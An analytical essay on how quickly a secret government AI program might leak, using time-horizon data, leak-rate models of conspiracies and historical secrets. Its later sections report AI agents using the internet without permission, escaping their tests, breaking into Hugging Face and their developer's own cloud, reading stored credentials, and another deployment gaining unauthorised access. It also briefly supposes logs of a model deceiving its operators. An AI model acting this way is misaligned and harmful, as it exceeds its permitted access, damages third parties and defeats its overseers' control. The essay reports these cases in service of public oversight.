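A model with seven times the time horizon is not seven times as dangerous, or even seven times as capable in any ordinary sense. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. METR's data support this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

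How much AI improves during a delay also depends on the kind of task. METR's main set consists mostly of self-contained technical problems that a computer can mark. In the November update, models also tried to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring about a secret program that needs good judgment to do harm. It is less so about hacking, because a model can practise attacks and see clearly whether each one succeeds.

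Some harms also increase in steps. In an invented example, an attack would take a human expert 30 hours, and a model has a horizon of 5 hours. On METR's curve, again with β at 1, the model has a 14% chance of completing the attack. After a year at the faster pace, the horizon is about 35 hours and the chance is 54%. After two years, the chance is 89%. The horizon grew sevenfold each year, while the chance of success roughly quadrupled in the first year and rose by about two thirds in the second. If one successful attack does all the damage, a three-month delay that includes the period when success becomes likely could be worse than a two-year delay that doesn't.

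The last row of the table simply extends the growth rates and is not a prediction. Starting from tasks of one working week, six years of growth at the slower rate would lead to tasks that take one person 25 years. At the faster rate, they would take more than 2,000 years, which is hard to interpret. METR had seen no sign that growth was slowing, but a process that will eventually level off can look exponential until it does.

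So far, forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The horizon reported in November was a working week, or about 40 hours.

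The doubling time could also shorten further as AI takes over more of the research. In November 2026 METR assessed how far AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarised the result as capabilities advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the horizon's doubling time also halved, the horizon would grow as much during a one-year delay as it otherwise would in two years, and the 7 in the table would become 48.

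Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, drew a stronger conclusion from the same assessment. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. Their simpler extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. If they are right, even a one-year delay could hide the most important advance in AI so far. But their model had just failed badly, and they wrote that they had published the new forecast quickly and might have made errors.

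These figures describe the best models from leading companies, and a classified program may move at a different speed. It might be slower, as the White House's June memorandum suggests. An agency that keeps the same model for two years has a growth factor of 1 over that time. A program might be faster if it has the newest models and plenty of computing power, and its staff use those models to build the next ones.

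### Public models as a warning

A critic of the pessimistic argument could reply that nobody has to wait for a leak, because if secret models are only slightly ahead of public ones, anyone who tests a public model learns roughly what the secret ones can do. This is a serious objection for company models. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimated that in early 2026 the models that leading companies had not disclosed were about two months ahead of the public frontier. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, a two-month lead makes it about 1.4 times as long. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found an even smaller gap in METR's chart of Anthropic's models, two of which seemed to be only about three weeks ahead of public ones.

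Testing the best public model in March would therefore have given a fair idea of what the companies' private models could do in January. This is far better than waiting years for an insider to come forward, and it takes no courage because the tester breaks no law or contract. Legislators could plan for what a secret model might do without knowing whether one existed.

The gap may not stay at two months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. AI Frontiers noted that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not release it for months. The article said that the gap would probably widen and that some important systems might never be released. The America First Policy Institute also thinks the gap is probably widening, because companies now give some models to selected partners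 before the public. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so outsiders have nothing of its own to test.

Outsiders would also find it hard to notice that the gap had widened. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public has little means of checking METR's conclusions. Even a steady gap of two months would matter more if progress sped up. At twice the pace, the secret model's horizon would be 1.9 times as long instead of 1.4.

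An agency could also train a model on specialised data, such as intercepted communications or the software of foreign weapons, and public tests of a general model would reveal little about the specialised model's abilities. Performance already varies widely between kinds of work. The OpenAI agents that handled 79% of checks on training runs failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. Companies may also weaken the public version on purpose. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research, among other areas. Someone who tested only Fable would underestimate Mythos in the fields where a secret program could do the most harm, although trusted partners with access to Mythos would not.

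Testing a public model as a proxy for a secret one gives the least warning when the harm comes from how people use the model. An agency could buy a publicly available model, use it to choose names for a watch list, and hide its mistakes. Tests of the public model might show that it makes such mistakes, but not that officials were relying on it or whom they had harmed. Similarly, doctors in the 1950s could study the effects of LSD openly, but the victims of the CIA's MKUltra program could not learn from that research that someone had put the drug in their drinks.

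## Whether major secrets leak quickly

There is a good case that a secret AI program would leak sooner than older secrets did, contrary to what the pessimistic argument assumes. Building an advanced model takes researchers, engineers, security staff and data centre workers, any of whom could expose it. They handle files they can copy in seconds, and many come from an industry with some sympathy for leakers. In the historical record, the programs that stayed secret longest began when files were on paper and jobs were for life, while the three secrets that began after 2000 all came out within five years. If an AI program has many insiders, and each is more likely to talk than a CIA officer was in 1953, it might stay secret for only a few months. The public would then get its warning in time, and the slow exposure of MKUltra would be irrelevant.

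### The 1970 task force

Some of the people who doubted that secrets last had spent their careers working with them. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on technology, appointed the physicist Frederick Seitz to lead a task force on secrecy. The task force's nine members included Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb. When the Pentagon asked for a figure, the members guessed that tightly controlled information might stay secret for five years on average, but warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. They also thought that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, and cited the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work as an example.

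They were experienced, but they had no data. They described the five-year figure as a guess, and their report has no list of dated secrets that a reader could use to check it.

A bigger problem is that the Pentagon had asked the task force how long classified information would stay secret from potential enemies, not from the public. The task force therefore counted spying and independent discovery as ways for a secret to end, though neither makes the secret public. One of its examples was the hydrogen bomb, which Britain and China soon developed for themselves despite costly American and Soviet precautions. The members also suspected that classification sometimes worked better against friends than against enemies. They noted that officials, reporters and technical journals often disclosed classified information, but added that these disclosures were frequently of doubtful reliability.

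They were also thinking mainly of scientific and technical information. They thought high-level plans needed much stricter protection and could stay secret for longer. This distinction matters because many of the harms a secret AI program could cause, such as putting the wrong people on a watch list, come from how officials use the system, and an adversary who steals the design may learn nothing about that.

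### Rivals and the public in the Manhattan Project

The American program that built the first atomic bombs shows that a secret can reach a rival long before it reaches the public. According to the Defense Science Board, the Soviet Union learned about the wartime work very quickly, despite its high classification. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and several other spies inside the project passed information to Soviet intelligence.

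American newspapers published fragments of the secret. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press described a secret town in New Mexico under the direction of Robert Oppenheimer and repeated some guesses about the work there, but did not identify it as work on an atomic bomb. Most readers learned that the bomb existed on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced that an American aircraft had dropped one on Hiroshima. The Army had then been running the project for about three years. The secret failed early by the task force's standard, but it held too long for the public to be warned before the bombing.

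Secrets may sometimes leak to the public more often than to rivals. An appendix to the FAS handbook, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, puts the number of spies at roughly one in 100,000 people with clearances. If every leak in Washington counted as a deliberate disclosure, the figure might be 10 to 100 times higher. This seems to give only limited support to the view that secrets reach the public quickly, because the appendix says its constants could be wrong by a factor of ten and gives no period over which they apply. It also raises the possibility that many Washington leaks are unofficial releases that somebody in authority wanted. Such a leak, for example a flattering story about a weapon, adds to the count without making a harmful program more likely to be exposed.

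### Peter Swire's falling half-life

More recently, Peter Swire, who served on the group that reviewed American surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures, argued in Just Security in 2015 that changes in technology and the workforce were sharply reducing the "half-life of secrets." Intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more were coming out much sooner, he wrote, and agencies should consider what would follow if important ones often lasted only months or a few years.

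Part of the argument is that leaks have become easy to publish. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, struggled to get them into print, and the New York Times' lawyers at first advised against it. WikiLeaks later showed that anyone could put many files online without a newspaper's help. Outsiders can also uncover secrets by combining small clues. Amateur astronomers around the world track spy satellites this way, and similar methods have revealed drone strikes and the flights the CIA used to move prisoners.

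Swire also thought that the people who keep secrets had changed. Agencies now rely on contractors who move from job to job, and some contractors have listed the names of classified programs on LinkedIn while looking for work. Nobody Swire talked to about Snowden in the intelligence agencies called him a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company thought that more than 90% of its employees would call him one.

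Finally, surveillance has become harder to hide. During the Cold War, agencies mostly listened from outside Soviet territory, which gave the targets no sign of it. Now they often break into networks, and the owners may notice. They also exploit the same phones and software that ordinary citizens use, which gives an insider a better reason to tell the public. And the data they want may sit with a small firm that has no tradition of keeping government secrets. Instagram, for example, had 30 million users and 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012.

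Much of this applies to AI. The developers' staff come from the industry that Swire described. A model that attacks foreign networks also leaves traces that its victims can find, though one that reads intercepted messages on an agency's own computers leaves far fewer.

The essay does not measure how long secrets last. Swire's main example is the theft of records on 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, which shows that hackers can steal government files but not that the public soon learns of hidden harms. The endnotes to *The Declassification Engine*, a history of American official secrecy, cite a 2017 Senate report for the claim that leaks have become more frequent. That is some support, but leaks could also become more frequent because there are more secrets, and each secret might still last as long as before.

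### A formula for exposure

A secret has a true half-life only if its chance of coming out stays the same from year to year. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model on this idea to test whether large plots, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed hidden. Grimes assumed that insiders generally want to keep the secret, that they leak independently of one another, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes everything. The model ignores discovery by outsiders.

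The simplest version has N insiders, each with the same leak rate p, meaning the chance per year that the person exposes the secret. Over a very short time Δt, one insider stays silent with probability 1 − pΔt. A period of t years contains t/Δt such intervals, so the chance of silence throughout is (1 − pΔt)^(t/Δt), which approaches e^(−pt) as the intervals shrink. All N insiders stay silent with probability e^(−pt) multiplied by itself N times, or e^(−Npt). The chance that at least one of them exposes the secret is therefore

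P = 1 − e^(−Npt)

Setting P to one half gives the median time to exposure:

t = ln 2 / (Np), or about 0.69 / (Np)

Doubling either the number of insiders or the leak rate halves the median time to a leak. The program's age makes no difference, so a program that has stayed hidden for ten years is no closer to exposure than a new one with the same number of insiders. If it first becomes dangerous in its eleventh year, the median wait from that point is as long as it was at the start.

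Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N as the yearly risk instead of Np. The two are nearly equal when Np is small, but Grimes's version can never exceed 1, so the median time to a leak can never fall below about eight months, even if a billion people know the secret. That did not matter much for his purpose, but it does for judging whether a leak could come within months. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) switched to weekly rates, which largely removes the problem. With weekly rates, a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms workers has an even chance of lasting about 5 weeks, compared with about 36 weeks under the yearly version. The formula above gives the same answer in any unit of time.

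### Where the leak rates come from

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out.

- PRISM was an NSA program for collecting internet users' data, which Snowden exposed in 2013. Grimes counted 30,000 insiders, the agency's entire staff, and six years of secrecy.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed Black men in Alabama who had syphilis and withheld treatment from them. Grimes counted 6,700 insiders, a modern figure for the officers of the whole service. The 25 years run from 1947, when doctors could have given the men penicillin, to 1972, when Peter Buxtun's disclosures brought the study to public attention.
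- At the FBI laboratory, examiners gave misleading forensic evidence that helped to convict innocent people. Grimes counted 500 insiders, roughly the laboratory's modern staff, and six years, from 1992, when Frederic Whitehurst was already complaining to superiors, to 1998.

The table puts the resulting rates into the constant-risk formula.

| Case | Leak rate per insider per year | Median time, 1,000 insiders | Median time, 30,000 insiders | Chance that 1,000 insiders expose the secret within 10 years |
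|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 4.09 in a million | 170 years | 5.6 years | 4% |
| Tuskegee | 4.20 in a million | 165 years | 5.5 years | 4% |
| FBI laboratory | 245 in a million | 2.8 years | 5 weeks | 91% |

At the PRISM rate, for example, the yearly risk for 1,000 insiders is 1,000 × 0.00000409, or 0.00409. Dividing 0.69 by this gives a median time to a leak of about 170 years. With 30,000 insiders the median is about six years, as expected, because the rate comes from that case.

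So the same model can support either side, depending on the rate used. At the PRISM rate, a secret AI program with 1,000 insiders would probably stay secret until after all of them had died. At the FBI rate, it would probably come out within three years. Even three years is slow when AI capability doubles in months, but most of the secrets in the historical table took much longer to come out.

The 60-fold difference between the PRISM and FBI laboratory leak rates comes entirely from the number of people used to calculate them, which is 30,000 for PRISM and 500 for the FBI. Both secrets lasted six years in Grimes's data, so the rates would have been the same if only 500 people at the NSA had known about PRISM. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the people involved from the difference.

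### How 1,000 people became too many

The model's best-known result is that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. This appears at first to contradict the table, in which 1,000 people at the lowest rate have a 96% chance of keeping their secret for ten years.

This is because Grimes set the threshold at a 5% chance of exposure and calculated how many people a plot could include without exceeding it. At the lowest rate, the limit is 1,257 people for ten years and 838 for fifteen. A group of 1,000 reaches the threshold after about twelve and a half years, but it still has a 95% chance of having kept its secret then, so "untenable" is an odd description.

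For particular conspiracy theories, Grimes used a much stricter test, calculating how long it would take for the chance of exposure to pass 95%. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would reach that point in 3.7 years. At the same leak rate, a secret shared by 1,000 people would take more than 700 years. The University of Oxford's press release, *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), said that fewer than 1,000 people could keep a scheme going undetected for more than a decade but did not mention the 5% threshold, so its readers had no way to notice the change of standard.

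The claim about 1,000 people is no evidence that a secret AI program of that size would leak soon. The moon-landing theory remains implausible, because it would still require an enormous number of people to stay silent.

### What the critics found

Within days of publication, a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out that when the number of conspirators fell over time, the calculated chance that their plot had been exposed could also fall. This is impossible, because an exposed plot cannot become secret again. In one curve, which followed 5,000 conspirators as they aged and died, the chance rose to 38% after 29 years and then declined.

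Grimes replied the same day that the point was useful and correctly noted that the error did not affect groups of constant size, which the paper's conclusions relied on. Grimes then fixed the equation in *Correction* (2016) so that the risk accumulates over time. In the original paper, even a single event with nothing further to cover up became too risky to keep secret with about 650 participants. The corrected figure was 1,328 over ten years.

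Other objections in nmrqip's thread were harder to fix. Martin Robbins wrote that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when the rate in one was more than 50 times higher than in the others. The economist Richard Tol also thought there were too few observations to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had cautiously used the lowest.

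Robbins and Tol were right, and the problem is worse than the spread between the cases suggests, because a single exposure is weak evidence of the rate that produced it. If PRISM's six years of secrecy were a random draw from a process with a constant risk of exposure, a 90% confidence interval for the median lifetime of such secrets would run from about 17 months to 81 years. Grimes's lowest rate is therefore not a safe lower limit, even if the headcount is correct.

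*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) is the most thorough critique of Grimes's estimate. It points out that all three cases are exposed secrets, so the estimated leak rate is too high for the same reason that lags in the historical table look too short. It also objects to counting whole institutions as insiders, since a small group can run a plot inside a large organisation without telling the rest. Counting too many insiders makes the estimated rate too low. If 1,000 people at the NSA knew about PRISM, the rate was 30 times higher than Grimes estimated.

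The second error is easy to misuse. The PRISM leak rate assumes that 30,000 people knew about the program. Applying that rate to an AI program that 1,000 people really know about gives a median of 170 years before a leak. If only 1,000 people really knew about PRISM too, the correct median is six years, so the 170-year figure doesn't support the pessimistic argument.

Hagen rejected the 25-year figure for Tuskegee. The study began in 1932, and its doctors deceived the men from the start, whether or not a cure existed. Counting all 40 years lowers the leak rate to about 2.6 in a million and raises the median time to a leak with 1,000 insiders to about 265 years. Hagen is surely right, because how long a secret was kept doesn't depend on when it became indefensible.

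Hagen's strongest objection is to the assumption that one leak is enough. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, who had worked at the NSA, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. Reporters covered some of this and Congress got involved, but little changed. Snowden succeeded because he brought documents. If only one leak in five persuades anyone, the effective value of p is a fifth of the rate at which insiders leak, and the median time to a credible exposure is five times as long.

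Grimes had acknowledged in the original paper that using exposed cases might bias the estimate, but thought his other cautious choices outweighed this. In a later article, published before Hagen's, he answered the complaint about small groups inside large institutions. He argued that such secrecy fails in science because outside researchers check one another's results, so they would either expose the fraud or have to join it. This is a good reply for vaccines and climate research, but it doesn't apply to a classified AI program, because outsiders cannot examine the model or repeat the tests.

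Other things being equal, a secret with more insiders is more likely to come out, and Hagen accepts this too. The formula is a reasonable way to work through assumptions about N and p, but the published values of p are not reliable enough to predict whether a particular program would stay secret for three years or a century.

### What changes the number of insiders and the leak rate

Compartments reduce N, the number of insiders, by dividing the work so that each person knows only a part, and many may not know what the whole project is for. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project. If all of them had been insiders, even the PRISM rate would give a 71% chance of public exposure within three years. If only 1,000 understood that they were building an atomic bomb, the chance falls to about 1%.

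Compartments also reduce careless talk. According to FAS, conversations between project workers in insecure places seem to be a major source of leaks. The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of workers, so 100 people form 4,950 pairs. The handbook's *Table G.1* divides this by a compartment factor. If the factor is ten, only 495 pairs remain. This calculation is crude, but it shows why separating colleagues can help even when all of them are loyal.

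The Defense Science Board warned that special access rules could keep out the competent people a difficult technical project needs. An agency that wants the best AI may therefore have to tell more people about the program than it would like.

Penalties reduce p, though probably not to zero, since frightened people can still make mistakes. Penalties also slow down the people who do speak. Hagen recounts that Whitehurst first complained to his superiors, then went to the Justice Department, and lost his job. His vindication took ten years. Drake tried official channels and Congress before going to a newspaper, and the government prosecuted him. The formula leaves out these delays because it treats a leak as instantaneous. For a warning, the delays may matter as much as the leak rate, since the insider has already recognised the harm while the complaints are still unresolved.

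Digital copying probably raises p and also makes a leak more likely to succeed. Klein described what he had seen, while Snowden gave reporters the agency's own files. An AI program should produce plenty of similar evidence, including test results and logs of what the model did. But computers also record who opened each file, which makes copying riskier.

The effect of staff culture depends on whom the program hires. Swire reported an enormous gap between intelligence officers' and Silicon Valley's opinions of Snowden, although the Silicon Valley figure was one executive's impression. And most people who approve of a whistleblower never become one. If the government required clearances for sensitive AI work at private companies, as the NSA was considering in December 2026 for cryptography, it could screen out some of the people most likely to leak. Those who remained might see nothing to report,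 like most of COINTELPRO's staff.

AI could change N more than any of these by doing work that insiders used to do. Suppose a program has 1,000 insiders in its first year, and AI agents then replace 900 of them. The corrected model adds up the insider-years when N changes, so ten years of this program contain 1,000 + 9 × 100 = 1,900 insider-years instead of 10,000. At the FBI rate, the chance of exposure within ten years falls from 91% to 37%.

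This example ignores possible leaks by the 900 people who left. They would still remember the program and might feel freer to talk about it, as Major Knight did after he left the Air Force, but they could not expose a danger that first appeared after they left. The remaining 100 would include most of the people who had the power to stop the program and the most to lose from a scandal, so their leak rate might also be lower.

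Automation could also make secrets leak sooner. An AI agent might send a secret file to the wrong place, or keep such complete records that one insider could copy the evidence of a whole year's work. Past secrets offer little evidence of how often this would happen. An agency could also use AI to search its employees' messages for leakers. On balance, automation seems more likely to lengthen the time a secret lasts than to shorten it, because it would fairly predictably reduce the number of people involved, while the new kinds of accident are harder to predict.

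### A program's existence and its harm

Calculations of this kind treat "the secret" as one thing, but a program's existence can be public while its harm is not. Tuskegee is the clearest case. The doctors published their findings in medical journals during the study, but the men did not know that they had syphilis or that the doctors were deliberately leaving it untreated. Hagen notes that a group of Black professionals, including Bill Jenkins of the Public Health Service, wrote an editorial condemning the study and sent it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, but nothing came of it. Buxtun too had tried several times before he succeeded in 1972.

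In an AI program, far more people are likely to know that a model exists than to know what it has done. Suppose that 2,000 people know about the program and 20 of them have seen logs of the model deceiving its operators. At the FBI rate, the median time until someone leaks is about 17 months for the program's existence and about 140 years for the deception. The 20 may be much more willing to speak, since they have seen something alarming, but each would have to be 100 times as likely to leak in a given year for the deception to come out as quickly as the program's existence.

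A leak that reveals only a program's existence still has some value as a warning, because reporters and legislators then know where to look. One unexplained word on the stolen FBI papers eventually led a reporter to sue for the COINTELPRO records. But such a lawsuit takes time, and it works only if the records still exist and a court will order their release.

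## How quickly recent AI secrets came out

Most of the AI secrets revealed so far came out within months, which seems to support the view that a secret AI program would leak quickly. Among the twelve older secrets, only the bombing of Cambodia and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib came out as quickly. The table covers seven recent cases. As before, a public account counts even if someone disputes it.

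| Secret | Earliest known date | First public account | Lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models escaping their tests and breaking into Hugging Face | Late May 2026 | 16 July 2026 (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 7 to 8 weeks | Victim's notice, then the company's admission |
| Weaknesses in widely used encryption | Between June and mid-October 2026 | 30 November 2026 (a hint), 2 December (official warning) | 7 weeks to 6 months | Leak, then official warning |
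| Google's work for Project Maven | September 2017 | 6 March 2018 | 5 to 6 months | Leak to a news site |
| Disputed wording in OpenAI's Pentagon contract | 6 February 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 7 months | Lawsuit for records |
| The part AI played, if any, in the Minab school strike | 28 February 2026 at the earliest | Disputed press reports, but no official findings by 26 November 2026 | Under 9 months for the press reports, still running for the findings | Officials talking to reporters |
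| Employees' fears about internal models | Unknown | 24 November 2026 | Unknown | Employees talking to reporters |
| The NSA holding back unreleased models | Unknown | 6 December 2026 | Unknown | Sources talking to a reporter |

If a model's time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.3 in seven weeks and about 3 in seven months. Delays of that length would leave the public somewhat behind the technology, but far less than a ten-year delay would.

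### The weaknesses in encryption

Encryption keeps messages and payments private using mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption methods. Post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, uses different mathematics and does not have these weaknesses.

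Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the US government promptly, but they have deliberately withheld the dates of their discoveries, so we can only estimate a range for the delay. Their private conversations with officials began in the summer. If they began no earlier than 1 June, the public waited at most about six months for the official warning on 2 December.

A pause in the research gives an estimate of the shortest plausible lag. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the Trump administration asked them to stop. Geo News reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that the company had lost nearly two months by early December. Anthropic presumably found its weakness before the pause, so the discovery was probably at least seven weeks old when the first hint reached the public.

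That hint came on Monday 30 November, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On Wednesday the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods immediately. The agency mentioned "recent discoveries" by AI companies but did not describe them (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On Thursday The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had paused their research at the NSA's request. On Saturday the two companies confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses.

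The leak on Monday probably did not force the NSA to speak on Wednesday. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected, but attributes this to the findings and to fears that China could steal the work. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, signed a statement supporting the move on the day of the warning. Officials would have struggled to brief so many companies and agree on a text with them in two days.

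The NSA said so little at first that even specialists misread the warning. Earlier that week, Anthropic had published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to that research, which would have meant that the danger lay in the methods the agency was telling people to adopt. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, then told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned other algorithms. On Saturday the companies also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

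People could still act without the details. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and could not say what was in it, but he told everyone to assume that the two most familiar older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, were at risk. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to newer encryption, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

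The months of silence were harmful because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If a hospital sent patient records using a vulnerable method in September and someone copied them on the way, the hospital can do nothing in December to protect those copies. Otto notes that systems bought today may also rely on the same cryptography for years, so an organisation that bought equipment that autumn may have chosen badly because it had no warning.

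The silence also may not have kept the knowledge from rivals. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right and the American discoveries came early in the summer, a Chinese laboratory could have made the same discoveries before the American public heard of them.

But there were good reasons to wait. The government needed time to prepare instructions, and thieves would have learned from an early announcement which laboratories to target. American officials also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei judged that the government and the companies had handled the matter well.

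The government itself had a strong reason to end the secrecy. The NSA cannot replace the encryption in every bank and hospital, so it had to ask the people who run those systems to do it. Officials whose own program is harming the public do not need the public's help in this way.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into its systems while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) and *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) give the main dates.

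- Late May: A team inside OpenAI noticed that agents, meaning models that act on their own, had used the internet without permission.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- A weekend in July: The agents broke into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the attack. It had already gone to the police, without knowing who was responsible.
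- 19 July: OpenAI's agents began to break into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.
- 26 August: OpenAI published a full technical report.

The first sign came about seven weeks before Hugging Face's notice and three months before the full report. This disclosure was about as fast as the exposure of the Cambodia bombing, but too slow to help Hugging Face. OpenAI had the evidence for five to seven weeks before the intrusion, but the staff who saw it did not recognise how serious it was. OpenAI later conceded that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

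The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company, and a user's account at a third service. They read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Booth said the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done far more damage.

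Hugging Face's notice did not stop the agents either, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems began three days later. In the notice, Hugging Face reported that someone had carried out an unusually automated attack, but it could not name OpenAI, the only organisation that could stop these models.

The disclosure was much more useful as a warning to everyone else. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the release of its Astra model. The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve its documents. All of this happened within six weeks of the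 victim's notice.

The public might have learned much less if there had been no victim outside the company. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents "have been happening for a while" internally. Companies had disclosed a few of these. The day before its admission, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its restrictions. In April, Anthropic had said that an internal deployment of its Mythos model gained unauthorised access, which the company realised when the model emailed a researcher. Neither case involved an injured company that could go to the police, so the developer could choose whether and when to tell the public.

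OpenAI's admission was also voluntary, since no law required it. The investigation might have led back to OpenAI anyway, so the company may have had a good reason to speak first. But the five days between the notice and the admission show that a victim can know about an attack without knowing who did it.

### Military AI

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone footage using AI. It discussed the program openly that year. Google won a share of the work in September 2017, but its role was not public until Gizmodo reported it on 6 March 2018, shortly after Google employees had discussed it on an internal mailing list. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

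Google decided to leave Maven about nine months after the work began. That is fast, and the employees deserve much of the credit. But Maven continued and grew without Google.

The next disclosure came from a lawsuit. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their AI. The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 8 September 2026 it published Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. The documents included a version of OpenAI's contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom turn down the military's requests. A separate document showed that OpenAI and the government had agreed on 6 February to an expanded version of the contract, seven months before publication.

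Seven months is quick for a disclosure of this kind, but the document was heavily redacted and it is still unclear whether it was the final contract. OpenAI says the wording came from an early draft and the company rejected it. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Even if the clause was in the final contract, it would show what the Pentagon wanted, not that anyone had been harmed.

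The worst harm in the table was a military strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In that war, an AI-enabled version of Maven built by the software company Palantir helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which American officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. When the article appeared on 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon still had not released its findings.

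Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The system reportedly also ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. He did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one.

All of these people have interests at stake. An official who blames the software may be protecting the officers who approved the target, and Palantir has a product to defend. Records of what the system recommended, what data it used and who checked the result could settle much of the dispute, but the military holds them. The deaths were public by June at the latest, but AI's role was still disputed at the end of November. An investigation might also find that AI had little to do with the deaths, in which case they would not count as harm from AI.

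The delay matters because the military can keep using the same system in the meantime. If AI did contribute to the strike, the same fault puts other people at risk, and neither they nor the legislators who fund the system know what to correct. If outdated intelligence was the main cause, restricting the AI would not fix the problem.

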